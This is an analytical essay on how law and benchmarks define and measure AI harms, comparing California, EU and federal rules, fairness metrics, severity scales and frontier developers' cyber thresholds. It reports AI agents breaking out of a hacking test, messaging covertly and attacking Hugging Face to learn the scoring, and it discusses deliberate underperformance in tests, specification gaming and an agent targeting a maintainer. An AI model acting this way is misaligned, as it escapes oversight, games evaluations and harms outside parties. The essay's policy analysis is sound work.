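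The single-incident rule also means that the legal definition does not track expected harm. A model that causes a thousand such thefts every year adds $2 billion to expected yearly losses. A model that adds a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a $1.5 billion attack adds only $15 million, yet only the attack would count as a catastrophe. The rule is defensible, since police, banks and insurers deal with ordinary theft every day and may be overwhelmed by a sudden disaster. But a benchmark built on this definition would not detect the larger expected loss.

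Cases in which several models contribute to the harm are more complicated. For example, a gang might ask one company's model to find a flaw in hospital software and a second company's model to write code that exploits it. The gang might then give the code to a small, freely available model, which breaks into hundreds of hospitals unaided and causes $3 billion of damage in one attack. A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being the main cause, so on that clause alone, both companies' models could qualify.

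The route clause excludes both companies' models, however, because people directed them and the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The small model did act alone, but if its developer trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model and the laws do not cover it. A $3 billion attack would then fall outside the definition. If the gang had wanted a biological weapon instead, and both companies' models had given expert-level help, both models could have qualified, because the weapons clause does not require a lack of oversight. Press accounts of the federal draft mention no such requirement for cyberattacks, but Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft mirrors SB 53's language, so it may contain one. The European definition of a serious incident would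 cover all three models more easily, because an indirect causal link is enough.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

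The agents' conduct fits two of SB 53's three routes to catastrophe because they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the intrusion does not count as a catastrophe, because it caused less harm than the quantity clause requires. Baker Botts reviewed the incidents that leading developers had disclosed by early November and found neither damages above $1 billion nor widespread deaths.

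California also requires developers to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and no public account of the intrusion mentions either. The fourth is a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

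Every element of that clause is open to dispute. Breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deceptive, though Tom's Hardware describes the agents as communicating surreptitiously, which would be closer to deception. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, so the exception for evaluations does not apply if "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, as the grammar suggests. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish, because the statute sets no baseline for measuring it. The escape might show that the models were more dangerous than anyone had thought, or only that the barriers around them were weak. Read in light of its purpose, the clause should cover an event like this one, but a developer could decide in good faith that it did not have to report it.

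The intrusion did far too little harm to reach the federal draft's $1 billion limit, but the draft concerns future risk, and the attack would be evidence that the same models could cause much greater harm. Officials would still have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

### What developers have to report

The California legislature wanted incident reports to help the government respond when capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public", but three of the four types of reportable incident require harm to have occurred first. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a highly dangerous model and hurt nobody, the theft would not be a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic's framework removes the harm requirement, so any unauthorised copying of the weights would count.

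This limits what regulators can learn. From January 2027, a California state agency will publish anonymised annual totals of critical safety incidents. These could start to give risk analysts the record of repeated events they now lack, but only for events that meet the definition. Aircraft engineers must consider even failures that slightly increase the crew's workload. A comparable record for AI would include escapes that harmed nobody, which are more frequent than disasters and may reveal the same weaknesses. SB 53 also exempts the individual reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot see how developers interpret the deception clause.

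The definition also determines when the reporting period starts. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. There was no deadline unless the deception clause applied. If it did, California's deadline was 4 August, and the deadline under the other two laws would have been 23 July had they been in force.

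In Europe, the scope of the reporting duty is open to a similar dispute. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI *system*, meaning a working product, while Article 55 concerns the *models* inside such products. The definition also requires one of the four listed harms to have occurred. The code of practice has a wider list that includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. Developers have five days to report such a breach, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

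A developer could argue that a voluntary code cannot broaden a definition in the Act, and that a clear list of harms protects it from having to report every failed experiment. The AI Office could reply that Article 55 exists to make developers manage systemic risks, and that a duty which begins only after the damage cannot serve that purpose. The Act also exempts testing and development before a model's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's July test began in an isolated environment, but by the end the agents were on another company's servers.

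On a narrow reading, the intrusion would be reportable only if it seriously harmed Hugging Face's property, breached rights such as those over personal data, or irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it.

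## Harms that resist a single number

Deaths, injuries and financial losses already have units, but the breaches of rights and harms to society that the European definitions also cover do not. To benchmark discrimination, manipulation, loss of control over an AI system or slow damage to public life, a regulator has to invent a unit, and the choice of unit partly defines the harm.

### Discrimination in hiring

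Discrimination in hiring has the most developed methods of the four harms because American officials have measured it for almost fifty years. In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the *four-fifths rule*. An official calculates what share of each racial, ethnic or sex group's applicants an employer selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a result is below 0.8, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact".

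Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and screening software passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 42/60 = 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The software can still be legal, but the employer has to show that it is relevant to the job and necessary for the business.

The four-fifths rule needs only two counts for each group, and an official can apply it without knowing how the software works or what its designers intended. But it is unreliable for small employers. If a manager chose among ten men and ten women by tossing a coin for each, one sex's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. The guidelines therefore tell agencies to be cautious with small numbers. The ratio also depends on whether officials count successes or failures. Software that passes 98% of men and 90% of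 women has a ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold, yet it rejects women five times as often as men.

The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines for a different reason. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The office objects to holding employers liable for unequal effects alone, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC had already told its offices in September 2025 to close complaints based only on such effects, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines,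 with a projected effective date of January 2027. Workers can still sue under Title VII. New York State, by contrast, added liability for discriminatory effects to its human rights law in December 2025.

The two sides in this dispute disagree about which outcome is unwanted, so a more accurate ratio would not settle it. One side wants to prevent unequal results that an employer can't justify, and the other wants to prevent unequal treatment.

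New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, uses a similar ratio but sets no minimum. It covers automated tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement in employment decisions. Employers who use these tools must obtain a bias audit and publish the results, including an *impact ratio*, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, because under city guidance employers need not act on the audit, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports.

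A rejected applicant might still use the published figure as evidence under the state's human rights law. But that depends on employers publishing it, and a December 2025 audit by the State Comptroller found significant gaps in enforcement, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### When definitions of fairness conflict

The four-fifths rule ignores whether applicants could do the job, so an employer might reasonably prefer to compare the tool's mistakes across two groups. Suppose the employer later learns which applicants were qualified. The tool's *precision* is the share of selected applicants who were qualified, and its *miss rate* is the share of qualified applicants it rejected. A tool with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both groups seems to treat them alike.

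Now suppose that half the applicants in group A are qualified but only a fifth of those in group B. These shares are the groups' *base rates*. For 100 applicants from each group, the results would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 35 | 14 |
| All selected | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified but selected | 15 | 6 |
| All unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
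| False-positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 6/80 = 7.5% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as one from group B. This may seem a minor injustice in hiring, but if software that flags benefit claims for suspected fraud had the same error rates, innocent people in group A would face investigation four times as often as those in group B.

The conflict follows from the definitions. If b is a group's base rate, then

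false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If a tool has the same precision and miss rate in both groups, its false-positive rates can match only if the groups' base rates also match. The exceptions are a tool that never selects an unqualified applicant and one that never selects a qualified applicant.

The same tool also fails the four-fifths rule, because it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.4. The employer could reach 0.8 by selecting 40 applicants from group B, but at most 20 of them would be qualified, so precision for that group would fall to 0.5 or less. The employer could instead select only 25 applicants from group A, but it would then reject at least half of that group's qualified applicants. Either change would remove the equal error rates that made the tool look fair.

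The base rates may also be wrong. Employers usually judge who was qualified from records such as past appraisals, which can contain the bias the test is meant to detect. Amazon abandoned a CV-scanning tool after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs. According to The Independent, it did so partly because it compared applicants with the company's own mostly male workforce. If biased managers had written the records behind the table, the gap between 50% and 20% would partly reflect their bias.

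Discrimination can be defined precisely in several ways, but a tool that satisfies one definition will often violate another. If a legislature requires only that software be "unbiased," whoever writes the test chooses the definition.

### Severity scales

Regulators also need to compare discrimination with quite different harms, if only to decide what to investigate first. They often use a *severity scale*, a ranked list of levels with examples of the harm that belongs at each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a scale with five levels and ten areas of harm. Four of the areas, with the descriptions shortened, are:

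| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
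| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

Some of the rows are hard to defend. Apartheid-like conditions are at the same level as a loss of $100 million. Level 4 includes both an accident that kills a few hundred people and a war that kills 900,000. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because the researchers raised the bottom of level 5 from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test and did not extend level 4 to close the gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that examples at the same level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

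Averaging the levels of the scale is also a mathematical mistake, because it assumes that the steps between levels are equal. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) draws on a theory in which numbers measure something only if the relations between the numbers match relations between the things being measured. A severity scale puts harms in order, so level 5 is worse than level 4, but it gives no reason to think that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2.

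If one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm and another has an even chance of causing level 1 or level 5, both average 3. Yet if the harm is physical, the first risk kills at most 99 people, while the second kills more than 500,000 on average. Relabelling the levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 1,000 would preserve their order but raise the second risk's average to about 500.

Saeri and colleagues used the scale in a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks they knew about, participants spread 100 percentage points across the five levels to show how bad they expected the harm to be by 2030.

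Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. But the average chance of level 5 harm was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real, but average severity would hide it even if it were. The chance of level 5 harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no extra precautions. With "pragmatic" precautions, which the study left largely undefined, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

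These percentages are opinions and may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and they rated only the risks in their own areas. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition that required 800 million deaths. A risk could also reach level 5 in any of the ten areas, so two experts who both answered 15% may have had different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the examples could move a risk across the 10% line. The study can help a government decide what to examine first, but a legal threshold set at 10% would depend too much on the scale's wording.

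### Manipulation, slow harm and loss of control

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The criteria cover the incident's severity, whether AI was a cause, and whether the incident falls outside the system's scope, is one of a few especially dangerous events, belongs to a pattern, spreads across borders, causes permanent damage, or was a near miss. The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to variations on them. Five incidents called for escalation, two for an alert to other governments, and three for no international action.

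The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign, which was severe and had an identifiable chain of events. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The criteria were much harder to apply to cases of manipulation and psychological harm.

Manipulation is difficult to measure because it resembles ordinary persuasion. A researcher can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot, but a sound argument changes opinions too. To call the change manipulation, the researcher has to show that the chatbot deceived people or exploited a weakness, and the size of the change doesn't show that. Researchers can more easily measure what chatbots say. Gomez and colleagues cite an audit in which ten chatbots repeated claims from a Russian propaganda network 33% of the time. Other researchers could repeat that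 test, but it doesn't show how many readers believed the claims or voted differently.

In another case, users of the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might be at level 2 or 3 on a severity scale, so an official who assessed the images one at a time would never escalate. Gomez and colleagues grouped the images because they had a common cause. Even then, the case did not reach level 4 in any one category, because the scale had no description that fitted distress or loss of dignity. It was at level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no rule for combining those ratings. The researchers escalated the case anyway, apparently on their own judgement.

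Slow harms are also hard to measure because they don't occur as separate events. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This doesn't establish how many of them the chatbot harmed, because some would have been ill anyway. Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing condition* for such a situation, in which harm continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. An alarm triggered by any sign of harm would sound continuously.

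One proposed method comes from banking, where firms expect some losses from fraud and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Companies would first have to agree on categories of harm. OpenAI counts users with certain risk factors, while Anthropic counts conversations that could severely "disempower" a user, so nobody can add the two figures together. Companies would then have to monitor the harm continuously before anyone could set a tolerance.

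This seems the most promising way to put a number on slow harm, but it treats the starting level as normal. If regulators allowed a 10% rise and reset the baseline each year, the harm could double within eight years without triggering an alarm. The method would also be hard to apply to a decline in public trust or a concentration of economic power, which have no agreed categories and have many causes besides AI.

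Loss of control is easier to specify, because a regulator can define it as an event without counting the damage. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues similarly call for immediate escalation when a developer loses control of a model, when someone copies a model's weights out of the company, or when a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction. The Hugging Face intrusion, which is hard to fit into California's reporting rules, would probably have met this criterion at once.

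One way to judge whether the damage is permanent is to check whether people can contain the problem, regain control, repair the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. These checks give some sense of the degree of harm without adding up deaths or financial losses.

Smaller cases are less clear. In one of the ten incidents, an AI coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its work, then publicly targeted them. Gomez and colleagues gave this incident an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it was impossible to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions.

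### Counts and rates

Measuring even a well-defined harm requires a denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much, reporting more of the failures or detecting them better. We can't tell which from a count of incidents. Officials can largely avoid this problem with self-driving cars by calculating crashes per million miles.

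An employer can calculate an impact ratio for its own hiring because it knows how many people applied, but there isn't enough data to calculate a national rate. According to Santoro, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose them.

The rate of harm from medical AI depends on the denominator. In an invented example, AI contributes to harming 12 patients in a hospital in one year. That year, the hospital's AI systems produce 6 million outputs, inform 60,000 clinical decisions and play some part in 20,000 patient visits. The rate of harm is then 2 per million outputs, 2 per 10,000 decisions or 6 per 10,000 visits. If a regulator set a limit of 1 in 100,000 without specifying the denominator, the hospital could comply by counting outputs, even though doctors never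 see most of them.

Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their record systems logged them. He also wants rates of harm broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one group. But these rates would not show that AI caused the harm. Researchers would also have to compare patients whose doctors used AI with similar patients whose doctors did not.

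### Precision and value choices

Perrier argues that regulators can't enforce ethical guidelines unless someone expresses ideas such as bias and harm as numbers, or at least as ranks. Psychologists have built scales for intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly either. A precise rule also has a political advantage. The four-fifths cut-off is arbitrary, but an employer can check a result against it, and a critic can propose nine-tenths. A ban on "unfair" software also requires someone to decide how much inequality to accept, but it leaves that decision to an inspector or judge in each case.

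Harms can be measured precisely without being reduced to a single number. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms, classifies computer failures by several separate measures. According to Gomez and colleagues' summary, these include whether a failure affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches at least two member states, or costs more than €100,000. Officials can apply these limits without converting hours of disruption into euros.

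The argument against numerical scores is that they make moral decisions look technical, a criticism Gomez and colleagues make of their own framework. Rating deaths, distress and political manipulation on the same five-level scale implies how much of one equals how much of another, and few people would notice that judgement, let alone vote on it. Harms that are easy to count, such as property damage, also tend to receive more official attention than diffuse harms or those that fall mainly on marginalised groups.

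This objection is strong against scales that combine unlike harms, but less so against measures of a single harm. The fairness example involves a value choice, but the arithmetic lets people see that choice and the trade-offs of each option. The greater danger is that a company or technical committee will choose the measure privately and report only the result.

### Rules without a number

If no measure is good enough, a regulator can rank harms by severity instead. A ranking helps officials decide which incident to investigate first. But they cannot multiply a rank by a probability to calculate expected harm, or say whether ten level 3 incidents are worse than one at level 4.

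A regulator can also ban a behaviour outright, often called drawing a *red line*. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists examples from the EU's AI Act, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. It compares these bans with the 1988 American ban on lawn darts, which followed only a few deaths. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026.

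A ban avoids the need to assign a numerical value to dignity or freedom. However, it does not measure how close a system is to a violation or distinguish one violation from a million. It may also still require judgments about amounts. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Someone must therefore decide how much distortion is material and how much harm is significant.

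The remaining option is to require a process, such as an audit or a disclosure. According to Santoro, federal health rules already make organisations describe their training data and how they manage bias, without requiring any particular result. However, a company can complete every step of a required process and still cause the harm.

Officials can start this process before anyone agrees on a threshold, and it can produce the data that a threshold would need. By contrast, a separate EEOC proposal, which the National Law Review describes as still at an early stage, would end the federal guidelines' requirement that employers keep hiring data by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, nobody could calculate the four-fifths ratio.

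## How an outcome benchmark differs from a capability test

The four-fifths ratio is a simple outcome benchmark. It measures unequal hiring, a result that a legislature wants to prevent, and falls as hiring becomes more unequal. Most tests of advanced AI instead measure how well a model performs a task. In one cyber test, a model tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The score shows how far the model gets, but it isn't enough on its own to work out how many real companies will lose money.

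### The features compared

| Feature | Capability test | Outcome benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Success at a task under set conditions | Harm, or the model's contribution to it |
| Meaning of a high score | The model is good at the task | The unwanted outcome is closer |
| Comparison case | Optional | Necessary for measuring what the model adds |
| Release conditions | Usually leave the score unchanged | Can change the result greatly |
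| What a low score supports | The model failed with these tools and this budget | The model, released in this way, adds little harm over the stated period |

A security firm looking for flaws in its own network would want a model that scores high on the simulated attack, while a regulator worried about criminals would want one that scores low. Yu and colleagues base their account of safety benchmarks on this difference. They argue that traditional benchmarks are *descriptive*, because they measure how well a model performs, while safety benchmarks are *normative*, because they judge a model by its potential to cause harm. Their example compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-5 (2025). GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently, so it scores higher on any descriptive benchmark. But a normative benchmark may rank it lower, because it can produce dangerous material, such as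 weapon designs, that GPT-2 is too weak to produce.

They also call safety benchmarks *sociotechnical*, meaning that the result depends on people as well as the technology. The knowledge that makes GPT-5 a useful chemistry tutor can also help someone who wants to hurt people. Examining the model alone won't reveal which use will be more common.

The GPT-2 example is a thought experiment, and many existing safety benchmarks would not give the ranking it suggests. Some measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Nobody trained GPT-2 to refuse, so it would do badly on such a test, even though its answers would be useless to an attacker. A benchmark with a normative purpose can therefore still rank the less harmful model as more dangerous.

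The way a model is released can change its result on an outcome benchmark without changing its score on a capability test. If the developer in the invented cyber example had given its model only to a few trusted security firms, the $600 million in added yearly harm might have fallen almost to zero, while the model's score on the simulated network would have stayed the same.

Passing a capability test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a model can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding software. Someone with better tools may succeed where the testers failed. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with a model called Astra. After preliminary tests, the company said it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached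 OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level.

A low score on an outcome benchmark can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. If the developer later publishes the model's weights, or criminals find a way around its filters, someone has to estimate the harm again.

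### Can, tends to, and has happened

Discussions of dangerous AI often merge what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what has happened because of it. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 shows how these differ. OpenAI's agents were able to break into another company's servers, and they chose to do so even though their task was to attack targets inside a test environment. But the damage was far below any legal definition of catastrophe. A hacking test run before July could have measured only the agents' ability.

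To find out what a model can do, testers try to get its best performance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes giving models extra software and computing power during tests, to match the systems that people are likely to build with them later. A developer that puts in less effort will probably report a lower capability for the same model.

To find out what a model tends to do, testers must leave it some choice. Two models might be equally good at breaking into networks, while one goes beyond its instructions in one run out of ten and the other in one out of ten thousand. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cyber capability in one chapter and "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in another (specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose). A model's tendencies can affect whether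 a company releases it. Google DeepMind may still accept the risk of a model that can get around basic oversight if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would lead to significant harm.

A model's tendencies can also distort measurements of its ability. If a model recognises that it is in a test and deliberately does badly, its capability score will be too low. Google's report has a section on this possibility for its chemical and biological tests.

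For misuse, the relevant tendency is how often a model complies with a harmful request. Yu and colleagues show how to combine this with data about use. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic requests, which seem like similar results. But in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, requests about self-harm made up about 0.05% of the total and hateful or toxic ones about 0.14%. Multiplying the share of requests the model accepts by how common they are gives:

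self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about one request in 91,000

hate and toxicity: 0.049 × 0.0014 = 0.000069, or about one request in 15,000.

People would therefore receive hateful or toxic answers about six times as often, despite the similar refusal rates. The calculation assumes that real users' requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's. It also can't measure how many people the answers hurt.

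Google has two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, one based on an outcome and the other on a capability. A model reaches the outcome threshold if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the capability threshold if it "can fully automate" the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model that Google had built but never used could reach the capability threshold but not the outcome threshold. The outcome threshold is easier to verify from Google's own records, but no one can verify it until the acceleration is already under way.

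### Google's and OpenAI's cyber thresholds

The two companies' cyber thresholds roughly correspond to the two kinds of measure. In the current version of Google's framework (3.1, dated 17 April 2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI.

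OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter to attackers. A model reaches the Critical level, as Astra did, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It still used the existing levels for Astra in September and appears not to have published a replacement since.

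OpenAI's framework gives a reason for each risk level, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces. A High model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by greatly increasing the number of attacks. But OpenAI can classify a model as High without showing that this would happen, whereas Google's definition includes additional harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore classify Google's threshold as based on outcomes and OpenAI's as based on capability. They note that the same model could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

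If tests show that a model can break into moderately well-defended small companies by itself, it meets the High level. Google would also have to judge how much criminals would gain over what they could do without generative AI, and how much damage they would cause. The extra damage might remain far from severe if companies used similar models to find and repair the same flaws within days. Conversely, a model that can't complete an attack alone might make thousands of skilled criminals somewhat more productive, and the extra harm could be severe even though the model had not removed any bottleneck.

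To reach OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons, a model has to help novices significantly more than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's cyber levels don't include such a baseline, although the phrase "existing bottlenecks" suggests a comparison with the situation before the model's release.

Google's wording is closer to an outcome benchmark than OpenAI's, but it isn't one yet, because "severe" has no number attached and nobody can measure how far a model is from the threshold. Google defines its levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and it checks for them mainly with capability tests. The threshold it applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, did not refer to expected harm but was probably easier to test. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the research organisation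 GovAI, finds a similar gap in the biological and chemical thresholds. A lower threshold concerns "significant" harm and a higher one "severe" harm, and Google does not explain how to tell them apart in practice. The critique adds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Google first assesses whether a model reaches a threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. It considers release conditions only if the model does. It then decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it treats small, private releases as potentially much safer than large, public ones. It also considers what other companies have released. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk, so the model could qualify for release despite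 exceeding the threshold.

California's definition of catastrophic risk rules out this comparison for information a model provides. Google allows it but concedes that its safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models that appeared in April 2026 show how much a company's response depends on the thresholds it chooses. Anterola and colleagues compare the models' results on the 32-step simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards, started a "Trusted Access" programme and published the test results.

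Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, sixteen days before GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that month that Mythos had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and in six of ten in a later evaluation. The model also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles and found a previously unknown software vulnerability by itself. Anterola and colleagues judge that it would have met OpenAI's High level.

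But it could not trigger a cyber level at Anthropic, because the company had none. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that automated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. That same month, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, stated that every member company, which includes Anthropic, had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Both can be true if Anthropic still described the risk without committing to a level at which it would act.

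The evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model is fairly weak. Both models completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so they differed only in how often they finished. Two models that each had a 40% chance of finishing would differ by four or more completions in ten attempts each about 11% of the time. The comparison of the companies doesn't require Mythos Preview to be stronger than GPT-5.5, only roughly as capable.

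Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations anyway. It also continued to apply its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which it had provisionally declared crossed for an earlier model in May 2025. The model therefore had safeguards despite the missing cyber threshold. Restricting access may even have reduced the danger more than OpenAI's measures did, because it limited how many people could attempt an attack.

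Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had announced in advance what would make it act, so outsiders could check whether it kept its commitment. Anthropic made its decision for one model and could have released the next one more widely without breaking any rule about cyber capability. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that both models would have crossed.

### The case for each measure

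The best argument for capability tests is that developers can run them before release. At that point the outcomes haven't happened yet, so an outcome benchmark can only forecast them.

Capability tests also require fewer assumptions about people. If a model cannot help with an attack, it doesn't matter how many criminals have access to it. Google relies on this argument when it treats models below all its thresholds as acceptable to release. The argument is sound as long as the company has identified the main routes to harm and its tests are hard enough to reveal the relevant abilities.

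Outsiders can also check a capability result more easily than an outcome estimate. An independent tester with access to the model can run the same simulated attack under the same conditions. To check a claim that restricted access keeps harm low, an auditor would need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the developer protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues warn that some of these figures may not be public. Their adjustments for release conditions are assumptions, so they describe the resulting estimates as illustrative.

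The best argument for outcome benchmarks is that the same capability can be tolerable in one setting and unacceptable in another. In September 2026, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release instead of making it public (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). Publishing the model's weights would have been far riskier, but its capability scores would have been the same. A law based only on those scores would have to treat both decisions alike, so it would either forbid fairly safe uses or permit dangerous ones.

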